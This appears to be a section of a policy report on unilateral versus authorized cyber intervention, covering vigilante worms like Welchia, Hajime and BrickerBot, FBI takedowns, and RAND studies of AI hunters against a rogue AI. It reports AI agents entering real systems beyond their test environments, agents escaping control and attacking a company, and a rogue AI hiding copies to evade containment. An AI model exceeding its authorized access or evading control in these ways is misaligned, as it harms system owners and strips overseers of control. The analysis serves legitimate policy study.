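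Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared two days later. According to Smarter MSP, it entered machines through the same flaw as Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and removed Blaster. It was programmed to delete itself on January 1, 2004. Nobody has publicly identified its author, so the main evidence of good intentions is what the program did.

Welchia searched for machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is present at an address. According to the NANOG slides, each copy targeted its host's block of about 65,000 addresses and three neighboring blocks. One machine doing this would have little effect, but a thousand infected machines on a company's network would send about 260 million pings if each worked through all four blocks. This helps explain why Welchia hit some networks much harder than others.

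The security firm Symantec reported severe disruption inside large companies, according to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003). A Symantec manager said that Welchia, which was supposed to help clean up after Blaster, was preventing administrators from doing so. Pearson (2003), in *Urgent*, passed on reports of badly slowed networks at several universities, some of which blocked all pings for a time. Rowe (2003), in *Re*, wrote that the pings "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University, though a power outage had added to the trouble. Smarter MSP reports that Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the US State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

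The best-documented victim is the US Navy. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) describes how web services for 50,000 computers came nearly to a standstill. Thousands of machines were infected before Symantec had an update that could recognize Welchia. The Navy contained the worm within days and never shut the network down, according to Captain Chris Christopher, one of the officials responsible for it. (Smarter MSP's account, in which Welchia shut down the Navy's unclassified system, seems to overstate this.)

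Blaster had not infected the Navy's network, because the Navy's antivirus software could already detect it. The Navy was also about to install Microsoft's patch, which it had been testing carefully because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia therefore provided a repair that the Navy was days from making itself, and caused a serious outage in the process. Christopher wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. He said of caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." A malicious worm could have entered through the same gap, so the authorized response was too slow here as well.

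Welchia presumably patched many machines that would otherwise have stayed vulnerable, and those patches would have outlasted the worm. But the reports from that week describe disrupted networks and don't count the repaired machines, so they can't establish whether Welchia did more good than harm.

The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003), in *Re*, called the episode "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms, citing a report that three quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network was unusable. One case cannot support so broad a conclusion, because a worm that sent pings more slowly would have avoided this failure. But a small test could easily have missed the problem. The traffic became serious only when many machines on the same network were infected, and the worm's author could not have reproduced that on a few computers at home.

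### Wifatch and Hajime

Later programs of this kind mostly targeted home routers, cameras and video recorders. Owners often kept the factory password, and many manufacturers rarely issued patches. An authorized repair might therefore never come, so someone considering acting alone has a better argument for it than Welchia's creator had.

Symantec publicized Linux.Wifatch in October 2015, about a year after a researcher noticed it on a home router. The firm estimated that it had reached tens of thousands of devices and saw no sign that anyone was using them for attacks. Wifatch shut off Telnet, an old remote login service that attackers often used, and left a message advising the owner to change the password and update the device. A group calling itself the White Team published the source code and said it had written Wifatch to learn, for fun and for security. The group could also send Wifatch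 commands, so owners who had never heard of the White Team depended on it to stay well-meaning and keep control of its software.

Hajime is the best measured of the four. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues followed it for months and recorded no attacks, as they report in the 2019 conference paper *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. Hajime's author claimed to be a white hat, a hacker who means to protect people, but the only evidence of that motive is the claim and the lack of attacks. Hajime targeted many of the same devices as Mirai, a botnet behind some of the largest attacks recorded up to 2016. Once inside a device, Hajime blocked four ports, the numbered channels through which other machines connect.

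The copies of Hajime found one another through the public network used for BitTorrent file sharing. Herwig and colleagues worked out where the copies would look each day, searched there every 16 minutes for four months in 2018, and collected a cryptographic key from each copy they could reach. They found about 40,000 active copies at most times and a peak of 95,746. They collected more than 10.5 million different keys in that time, but this number overstates how many devices Hajime infected, because a device got a new key each time Hajime reinfected it or updated its main program.

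The protection was also brief. The median copy of Hajime lasted about five hours. During a ten-day period without updates to the main program, only 18% of copies lasted more than a day. Herwig and colleagues suspect that devices often restarted, lost Hajime and were then reinfected, but they could not confirm this. After a restart, a device would be open to infection by whichever program reached it first.

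Hajime's repairs were incomplete even while it was running. In March 2018 it began entering routers made by MikroTik, using a method from leaked CIA files. The four ports it blocked did not include any of the ports it used to enter those routers. Internet providers also use one of the four, port 7547, to manage customers' routers remotely, so blocking it may have delayed some official repairs.

Hajime was presented as protecting devices, but it also generated a lot of attack traffic. When it tried one of its methods on a device that was not vulnerable, the device often mistook the attack command for an internet address and tried to look it up. Herwig and colleagues found traces of these lookups at one of the servers at the top of the internet's address directory. Of about 125 million attempts recorded over 16 months, 96.6% came from Hajime and 3.3% from Mirai, the botnet it was competing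 with. These figures cover only one method of entry, and Mirai had others.

Whether Hajime reduced attacks is unknown. Herwig and colleagues cite earlier research that put Mirai at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of 2016 and about 100,000 in 2017. Hajime may have contributed to the decline by infecting some devices first, but they did not test this. They also observed the botnet from outside, so they could not tell how many cameras or routers stopped working properly.

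A larger danger was that Hajime's author could have used its update system to turn the copies into attackers. Most copies checked for instructions at midnight, and nearly all of them adopted a new version of the main program soon after its release. In April 2018 the author sent every copy a version of Archimedes' boast that with a lever and a place to stand, he could move the world. Even if the author never meant to attack anyone, other people had reason to try to steal control of the network.

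### BrickerBot

Someone using the name Janit0r wrote BrickerBot to stop insecure devices from joining botnets like Mirai. The program logged in to a device with factory passwords, overwrote its storage and cut its connection. The name comes from "bricked", a term for a device that no longer works. Janit0r described destroying a device as a fallback for when the program could not secure it.

The security firm Radware discovered BrickerBot in March 2017, when a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attacks, recorded 1,895 attempts in four days. In April its author claimed to have disabled more than two million devices, and by December the claim had grown to more than ten million. Nobody has verified either number. Radware's figure is reliable, but it counts only attempts on a decoy, not destroyed devices.

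Some of the damage is better established. Sierra Tel, a small internet provider in California, had to repair or replace customers' modems in April 2017 after BrickerBot and another malicious program had been active on them. That summer, an attack that Janit0r took credit for affected about 60,000 modems in India. Most of the people who lost their connections had not chosen an insecure modem, because their provider had supplied it. Some may have needed the connection for work or to call for help.

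BrickerBot solved the problem of short-lived protection, since a destroyed device cannot rejoin a botnet. But a vigilante who wants a lasting effect on a device with no available patch has few gentler options. An authorized repair may never come for such devices, but that does not make acting alone a good choice if the only options are a block that lasts five hours or destroying the device. The earlier calculations about delay assumed that a good defense existed, and for many of these devices there may have been none.

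### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents were testing Anthropic's security, not retaliating for an attack. It is disputed whether Anthropic had authorized everything they did. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral worked under a program that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules and not disclosing everything it did. If Anthropic is right, at least part of the testing was unauthorized.

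The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Anthropic could consent to tests of its own systems, but its consent would not necessarily cover an attack on a vendor's product. Cathedral says it told the vendors about the flaws. It has not publicly named the vendors, for security reasons.

Both companies agree that the agents reached sensitive information. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It says the agents did not reach its source code, its models' trained parameters or customers' conversations with its AI. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic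 cut off access the same day. This stopped the intrusion, but outsiders had already seen employees' salaries.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree more about what the test showed. Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for American companies, since flaws in ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced AI developers. It also said it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic also said that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Both accounts of the timing could be true if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the successful attempt.

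The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, to review the report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. He also called the risk from connected third-party applications an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). His assessment supports Cathedral's claim that the flaws were serious, but it does not settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

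People familiar with Cathedral said it wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because it was founded to sell AI security tools to government and business. Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had started the company only months earlier. It had raised $160 million, and an official said three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic had reason to play the incident down because it was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Outsiders should therefore be careful with either company's account of how serious the breach was.

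### Companies that reported flaws and stopped there

Other capable actors have found weaknesses and left the repairs to those responsible for the software. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers other software only if Anthropic has authorization to examine it. By November 2, 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

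That means about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch. Some reports were probably recent, and some projects may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic. Even so, the figure gives some idea of the risk of waiting for other people to act. Once a patch exists, the owners of affected machines still have to install it, as the Navy found in 2003.

Researchers at Alt Security, another security firm, also disclosed the flaws they found. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that their controlled experiments uncovered dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately remained unfixed. Publicity may speed up repairs, or the firm may have waited for the fixes before publishing. Yuval Elbar,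 one of the researchers, said that the findings had frightened him, and added, "But I'm the good guy." The White Team and Janit0r could have said the same, but outsiders have a better reason to trust Elbar because his team kept to controlled experiments and released nothing onto strangers' machines.

Two other cases in 2026 involved AI entering systems without permission, but neither was defensive. In September, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and then warned that the AI industry was not ready for its own technology's security risks, according to 凤凰网. In the other case, Claude itself went outside its test environment. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which the model had compromised outside organizations' real systems. An agent that a company sends to repair one set of machines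 might enter others too.

### Whether the curse explains these cases

Welchia fits the model of the curse fairly well. Programmers could already learn from Blaster how to exploit the flaw, so many of them could have written something similar. Subscribers to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, were discussing defensive worms on August 18, the day Welchia appeared. Symantec and other security firms had the skills to release one but limited themselves to antivirus updates for their own customers. Welchia's author apparently wanted to help, gave the program an end date and badly underestimated the traffic it would cause.

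Security firms that didn't release a defensive worm may have held back for reasons unrelated to the harm it might do. Fear of prosecution or losing customers could have stopped even a firm that expected the worm to work perfectly. Nobody recorded what these firms thought a defensive worm would achieve, so their restraint is weak evidence that they expected harm.

Herwig and colleagues left a better record of why they held back. They considered several ways to cut Hajime's copies off from their author, such as filling the relevant part of the BitTorrent network with impostors or blocking the addresses of infected devices. They concluded that none would work well enough without making BitTorrent worse for its users, and that blocking addresses could cut off innocent people who shared those addresses. Instead, they notified internet providers where they could. These capable people held back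 at least partly because of side effects, although they were considering how to stop Hajime, not whether to release a program like it.

BrickerBot does not fit the model well, because its author knew that it would destroy devices and thought the result was worth it. The devices' owners would presumably have disagreed even if everyone had known exactly what would happen. This is closer to the conflict of interests in the geoengineering games than to an honest mistake about a shared goal. Cathedral's case is also mainly a conflict of interests. Wifatch's and Hajime's authors may have been right that their programs would do little damage, and there is too little evidence to call them overoptimistic.

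These programs also interfered with one another, as expected from the earlier discussion of simultaneous launches. Hajime's port blocks kept out other would-be protectors as well as attackers. Once that protection lapsed, BrickerBot could destroy a camera that Hajime had protected a few hours earlier.

### Successes and failures that nobody reported

Two of the four programs, Welchia and BrickerBot, clearly did serious harm. If half of all proposals are good, the model predicts a similar share of harmful launches, about 49%, for a group of twenty naive actors, and 16% if a single actor made every decision. But four cases are very few, and they are the ones that attracted attention.

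Harmful programs attract more attention than harmless ones. The Navy noticed Welchia because the worm slowed its network, but a program that patched a router and deleted itself might leave nothing for the owner to notice. If only 16 of every 100 launches did harm, and people heard about 90% of the harmful ones but only 15% of the rest, they would hear about roughly 14 harmful launches and 13 harmless ones. Just over half of the known cases would then be harmful. Unequal reporting alone could therefore produce the pattern in the record, even if lone defenders usually did well.

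Failures can also stay hidden. The owner of a dead camera will probably blame the manufacturer and buy another. A company whose unauthorized defense broke a hospital's network would have strong legal reasons to keep quiet, and investigators might blame the original attack for the damage. Even when a program generates a lot of traffic, its infections can be hard to count. According to the NANOG slides, network telescopes, which monitor unused internet addresses for signs of worms, would have missed many of Welchia's infections because it mostly scanned addresses near those of the machines it had infected.

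Claude's accidental intrusions show that such events can go unreported for months. The earliest happened in April 2026, but Anthropic disclosed it only in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records. A defender that kept no such records, or chose not to search them, might never learn that its agent had damaged someone else's machine.

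## What happened when courts and governments authorized intervention

Authorized operations leave better records than vigilante programs because someone has to tell a judge beforehand what the software will do. The US Justice Department has published many of these records, which give dates, methods and limits but come from the side that carried out the operations.

### Removing web shells from Exchange servers

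In 2021, the FBI entered hundreds of private email servers without asking their owners, the closest authorized counterpart to the opening example. The servers ran Microsoft Exchange, email software for organizations. Hackers had left web shells on them, small hidden files that let an intruder control a server remotely. The timeline comes from the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), which includes the FBI's application to the court, and from the department's announcement (2021).

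| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hackers whom Microsoft links to the Chinese state begin using unknown flaws in Exchange |
| March 2 | Microsoft discloses the flaws |
| Early March | Other hackers attack servers whose owners have not yet installed the patch |
| March 10 | The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency publish joint advice |
| March 31 | A scan shows that hundreds of one early group's web shells are still in place |
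| April 9 | The 14-day period for which the FBI requests access begins |
| April 13 | The FBI removes the web shells and the government asks the court to unseal the papers |

By one estimate in the warrant application, the hackers had compromised at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide. A federal rule lets one magistrate judge authorize remote searches nationwide if the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts. The FBI knew where each web shell was and had the passwords. Its agents logged in through each shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that deleted it. They had tested the command on an FBI server, where it affected no other files, and briefed an outside expert. The warrant did not allow them to copy anything else or change how the servers worked.

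The removal came six weeks after Microsoft's disclosure, but the court caused little of that delay. The application cites the March 31 scan, so finishing it and getting the judge's approval probably took nine days or less. For the first 29 days, the authorities relied on owners to clean their own servers. Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers, which left the FBI far fewer to enter than in early March. The FBI expected most of the remaining owners never to act, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

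The Justice Department acknowledged that the operation did not patch the flaws or look for other malware. If an owner still had not installed the patch, hackers could have broken in again the same day. Welchia did install a patch, but patching a stranger's email server is much riskier than deleting a file the owner never wanted. The FBI accepted a less complete repair to lower the chance of breaking something.

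Owners had no say beforehand. The FBI asked to delay formal notice until as late as May 9, arguing that publicity would let the hackers alter their web shells. It then emailed owners, or their internet providers if it had no address for them. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange*, called removing malware without the owners' knowledge an apparently novel approach for the FBI. If a server had failed, its owner would at least have known whom to complain to, unlike the owners of cameras that BrickerBot destroyed.

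### Deleting PlugX

PlugX is malware that spreads on USB drives and lets hackers steal files. One version received commands from a single server, and Sekoia, a French security company, found a way to send infected computers a command that made the malware delete itself. Sekoia could have tried to clean thousands of strangers' computers alone, but it reported its finding to the authorities and worked with French police, who gained access to the server.

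That choice caused delay. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, at least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the first American warrant dates from August 28, 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI obtained nine in a row. Dark Reading's *FBI Wraps Up Eradication Effort of Chinese 'PlugX' Malware* (2025) reports that the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, and that the government announced the operation on January 14.

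In just over four months, the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Counting infected internet addresses can overstate how many infections it missed, because one computer can use many addresses over time. But the FBI could reach a computer only when its malware contacted the server, so a computer that stayed off throughout the operation would have kept its infection.

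The FBI had run into the same problem with Emotet, another botnet, in early 2021. In a later warrant application, the Justice Department (2021) reported that about 2,000 US computers had received a law enforcement file between January 26 and February 19, while thousands more with recent active infections had not. A government can therefore have permission to clean every infected machine in the country and still be unable to do so. A vigilante who relied on the attackers' own control system would have the same difficulty.

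### Operations in 2026

American authorities announced at least three large operations in 2026. In April, the FBI reset home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords and emails. The hackers had been stealing login details for these routers since at least 2024. CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI’s router takedown that cut off APT28’s ‘tremendous access’* reports that they had compromised more than 18,000 routers and infiltrated over 200 organizations worldwide.

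The FBI's commands restored the routers' settings and blocked the hackers' way back in. The Justice Department says that the government tested the commands extensively on the affected models, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and that they did not affect normal use. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button. According to the Justice Department, the earlier Moobot operation, also aimed at routers under Russian control, used firewall changes that owners could reverse. Reversibility is a big advantage over BrickerBot, since an owner could usually have fixed a mistake in a few minutes instead of having to replace the router.

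The FBI has become more willing to change other people's equipment. Its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, told CyberScoop that the bureau's operations against Russian router botnets had progressed from redirecting internet domains in 2018 to removing the hackers' tools and blocking their return. Outsiders have less information to judge the results by. MeriTalk reports that officials did not say how many routers the April operation targeted.

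On August 31, the security firm CrowdStrike worked with several governments to cut more than 15,000 infected computers off from the operators of Sality, a botnet that had existed since 2003. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that Sality had no central server to seize because infected computers passed commands to one another. CrowdStrike had to study the malware in depth and called the operation its most complex botnet takeover. The computers were still infected afterward, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation and internet providers began finding and notifying their owners, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

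The third operation, announced on November 12, 2026, removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. Gootloader, which gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' computers, had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and contributed to about $28.8 million in losses, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

Delays of eight or twenty-three years don't measure how fast the authorities could act in an emergency. For most of that time, investigators may not have been looking for a way to stop Sality, and they had many other botnets to deal with. The Exchange operation is a better guide because the FBI was responding to a sudden wave of attacks.

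### The No-IP seizure

In 2014, a federal court approved an intervention that went badly wrong. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives people a fixed internet name for a home computer or camera whose numerical address keeps changing. Criminals used some of these names to control infected computers. On June 19, Microsoft asked the court to let it take over 23 No-IP domains under which customers had their own names. The judge agreed on June 26, according to Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit.

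Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let the rest work normally. CRN's *Microsoft Gives Back Some Domains Seized From No-IP.com* reports that it was targeting 18,472 names. But nearly five million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, according to No-IP (2014). One customer could no longer check on his aging father through the family's security cameras. No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle billions of requests, while Microsoft blamed a technical error.

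The judge had heard only from Microsoft. The court found that Microsoft was likely to prove that No-IP had negligently enabled crime and failed to stop it, according to the order quoted in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014). Microsoft told the court that it would let traffic through to other names, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". The digital rights group EFF points out that this suggested No-IP might have no innocent users, when it had millions. If the judge had heard from No-IP, the company could have corrected that, questioned whether Microsoft's servers were big enough, and explained that it had abuse staff and was already in contact with Microsoft executives.

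Microsoft argued that the hearing had to be secret because the criminals would otherwise move to another service. EFF replied that this justified hiding the plan from the criminals but not from No-IP. The FBI gave a similar reason for not warning Exchange owners. Its reason was more convincing because it could not easily have told hundreds of owners without the hackers finding out, while Microsoft needed to tell only one company.

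The seizure became public on June 30. Microsoft began returning the domains two days later, and No-IP had 18 of the 23 back by July 3. The companies settled on July 9 and agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved and said it regretted the inconvenience to customers. It also said No-IP had acted immediately after seeing the evidence. Microsoft could probably have gotten much of what it wanted by sharing that evidence with No-IP before seizing the domains.

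The voting figures are based on the assumption that people's errors are independent. A judge who hears only the applicant's evidence can check whether the law allows the plan, but will probably share the applicant's mistakes about how many people it will affect. The error resembles the one made with Welchia, since both defenders underestimated how much traffic they would have to handle at full scale. The main difference is that No-IP knew who had taken its domains and how to reach them, so the damage lasted days.

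### Leaving the repair to owners and internet providers

Governments can also ask owners to clean their own machines, which avoids the danger of breaking strangers' equipment, but the Conficker worm shows how slow this can be. Security researchers had taken over the addresses that infected computers contacted for instructions, so the attackers could no longer use the botnet and researchers could watch it shrink. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used six years of these contacts to compare clean-up rates between countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. National centers set up to help people remove malware had no visible effect, and differences such as the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries.

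Some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, so the study is probably too pessimistic about an urgent threat. Stronger pressure on owners can work much faster. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial with 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, leaving them able to reach little more than a page explaining how to fix the problem. Others received only an email, and a control group received nothing.

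Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while email did no better than sending nothing. But 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared in the control group and on two other networks where nobody notified customers, so quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which may explain many of these recoveries. Only 5% of the customers who removed the infection were reinfected within five months. Test devices in the laboratory were reinfected within minutes, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

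These results date from before AI-assisted attacks, and Mirai was unusually easy to remove. Even so, they suggest that an internet provider can do a lot about infected devices without entering them. Quarantine can harm a household that needs its connection for work or medical equipment, but the provider, unlike a vigilante, can restore the connection when the customer calls.

Authorities can also target the criminals' services instead of the infected machines, but the effect may not last. Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used records of attacks, web traffic and criminals' online discussions to study police seizures of websites that charge to knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic. After the first wave of seizures, in December 2022, more than half the sites came back, typically within a day. All the sites seized in a second wave came back, typically within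 two days. The returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, but the drop in attacks worldwide lasted six weeks at most. A defender who spends months getting permission for a seizure may therefore reduce attacks for only a few weeks.

### Authorized response compared with AI-assisted attack

Attackers were getting faster before they had AI agents. The security firm Mandiant (2024) reported in *How Low Can You Go?* that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those exploited in 2023. In the Exchange case, exploitation began two months before disclosure, and other groups joined within days of it.

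Current evidence on AI is more about how fast an attack proceeds than how long it takes to turn a new flaw into an attack, though the Toronto worm did exploit some recently published flaws. The next table compares the speed of AI-assisted attacks with that of the authorized operations.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Fastest AI-assisted intrusions in the FBI's alert | Under 3 hours |
| Toronto worm reaching half its test network | About 5 days |
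| Microsoft's No-IP request to the court order | 7 days |
| Exchange scan to the start of the FBI's access period | 9 days |
| Quarantine clearing 92% of Mirai infections | 14 days |
| Exchange disclosure to removal of the web shells | 42 days |
| First PlugX warrant to the end of the last | 128 days |

None of these authorized responses would have stopped a three-hour intrusion, but a vigilante probably wouldn't have either, since someone has to notice the intrusion first. The comparison matters more for threats that spread over days. If a worm infected half the internet's vulnerable machines in five days, a response as slow as the Exchange one would come after most of the damage was done. Even a nine-day delay would usually exceed the break-even delays calculated earlier for a threat that doubles every day.

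However, many of the attacks officials have described don't need such a response, because owners could prevent them by following standard good practice, which requires no one's permission.

### Steps that could happen in advance

Much of the delay in these cases came from work that the authorities could do before an attack. In the Exchange case, they waited four weeks to give owners a chance to act. They could decide in advance how long to wait for each type of threat, such as days for a hidden file that nobody is using and hours for a worm that is shutting down hospitals.

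Judges can already approve interventions quickly. In the PlugX case, the FBI agent swore to the ninth application by telephone, and the FBI obtained each new warrant on much the same grounds as the last. Standard applications and a judge on call could plausibly reduce the time for approval to hours. The judge would still need reliable facts about side effects, as the No-IP case shows. An independent engineer, also on call, could question the applicant's estimates without warning the attackers.

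Testing is harder to speed up because it depends on the equipment. Authorities could keep common routers, servers and hospital devices in a laboratory to test new commands, and check in advance that their own servers can handle the traffic. Lists of contacts at internet providers would help them notify owners quickly. But no laboratory will hold every device, and somebody still has to study new malware before anyone can test a way to remove it.

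Finding a way in may be the hardest step to prepare. In the Exchange, PlugX and Moobot operations, the FBI used an opening or a command that the attackers had already created, so it didn't have to break into the machines itself. A worm with no central server and no delete command might offer no such way in. CrowdStrike's difficulties with Sality suggest that stopping such a worm could take a lot of expert work, though AI may now speed up some of it.

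Authorization also applies only within a country's borders. The FBI's PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States, and French authorities led the wider operation. Governments could agree in advance on who contacts whom and which evidence each court will accept. Without such agreements, a worm could keep spreading from countries that had not yet approved a response and reinfect unpatched machines elsewhere.

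## War games and technical studies of AI sent against a rogue AI

The FBI, Microsoft and the people who wrote the vigilante programs were all fighting software that humans had written and could direct. A rogue AI acts outside human control, in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. If one copied itself onto machines around the world, a company might think it had to release its own AI to hunt down the copies.

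Nobody has reported such an outbreak. The nearest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that current models may have some of the abilities a rogue AI would need. It rates the evidence as weak, but attributes this to immature testing methods and does not conclude that the risk is low.

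### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI was spreading worldwide and threatened an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at responses that have global reach and that the country could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. One is tool AI, meaning narrow AI with little or no independence, and he describes two forms of it.

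Digital vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into machines, stay there, and rewrite themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Vermeer is unsure whether they could compete with a powerful opponent.

Hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. It would need to be as able to break into machines as the rogue AI, skilled enough to beat an opponent that adapts, and either under human control or aligned with human goals. Its main advantage might be hardware, since it could use whole datacenters while a rogue AI would probably have to steal processing power from scattered machines.

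Both tools would enter machines without their owners' permission. Digital vermin would also slow those machines by design, whereas Welchia slowed the Navy's network by accident.

Vermeer also examines two cruder options. One is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike. The other is to shut down the internet, which might slow the rogue AI's spread but would not remove it, and people would have to organize the clean-up without the internet. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He gives tool AI a relatively better chance, though it remains highly speculative.

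A private company has no nuclear warheads and could not shut down the internet, but a leading AI developer might be able to build a hunter/killer. Vermeer considers the hunter/killer the most promising response, and it is also the one a company could most easily launch alone.

### Losing control of the hunter

Vermeer suspects that no hunter/killer can be both strong enough to win and restricted enough for people to control. The rogue AI would have no restrictions, so any limits on the hunter/killer might make it lose. Better hardware might compensate, but only if more processing power makes an AI more capable in this kind of fight. Digital vermin involve a similar trade-off. A kill switch would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional.

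*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states will inevitably develop fully autonomous cyber weapons and could lose control of them, with catastrophic results. A company that built an AI during an emergency to hunt a rogue one would have less time to test it than a military that had spent years developing one.

The danger also grows with the number of launches. Suppose, for illustration, that each hunter has an independent 10% chance of escaping control. If 17 of 20 companies launched one, as the model of the curse predicts for a beneficial defense, the chance that at least one escaped would be 83%. The hunters might also mistake each other for the rogue AI and attack.

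Vermeer suggests using tool AI first and then restricting the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading further. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would instead contain the rogue AI first by cutting off the datacenters, networks or power it needs, because AI hunters cannot contain it quickly. The hunters would then look for whatever was left. For example, a rogue AI might hide pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it once governments relax the containment.

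The order matters a great deal to the case for acting alone, because a hunter AI is less urgent if people need it only after containment. Waiting would still do harm, since hospitals and food suppliers depend on the same networks and power as the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher's order, with containment first, seems safer because any AI needs electricity and processors, while a hunter has to defeat an opponent that may be more capable. Nobody has tested either approach against a real rogue AI.

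### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also run an exercise on the decision with people who might have to make it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Its 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held top positions, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

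In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, officials have learned that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and they do not communicate with anyone.

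Every group debated who was behind the attack, because the answer determined what to do.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favored | What it required from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership, if possible |
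| A rogue AI | Lock down networks before it spreads further | Rapid cooperation |

The United States could hardly prepare to fight China over Taiwan while asking China to help with a worldwide shutdown. Smith and colleagues report that participants therefore wanted a much faster way to trace attacks. Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating datacenters that the attacker might have entered.

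In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the rogue AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected datacenter to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought the AI had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

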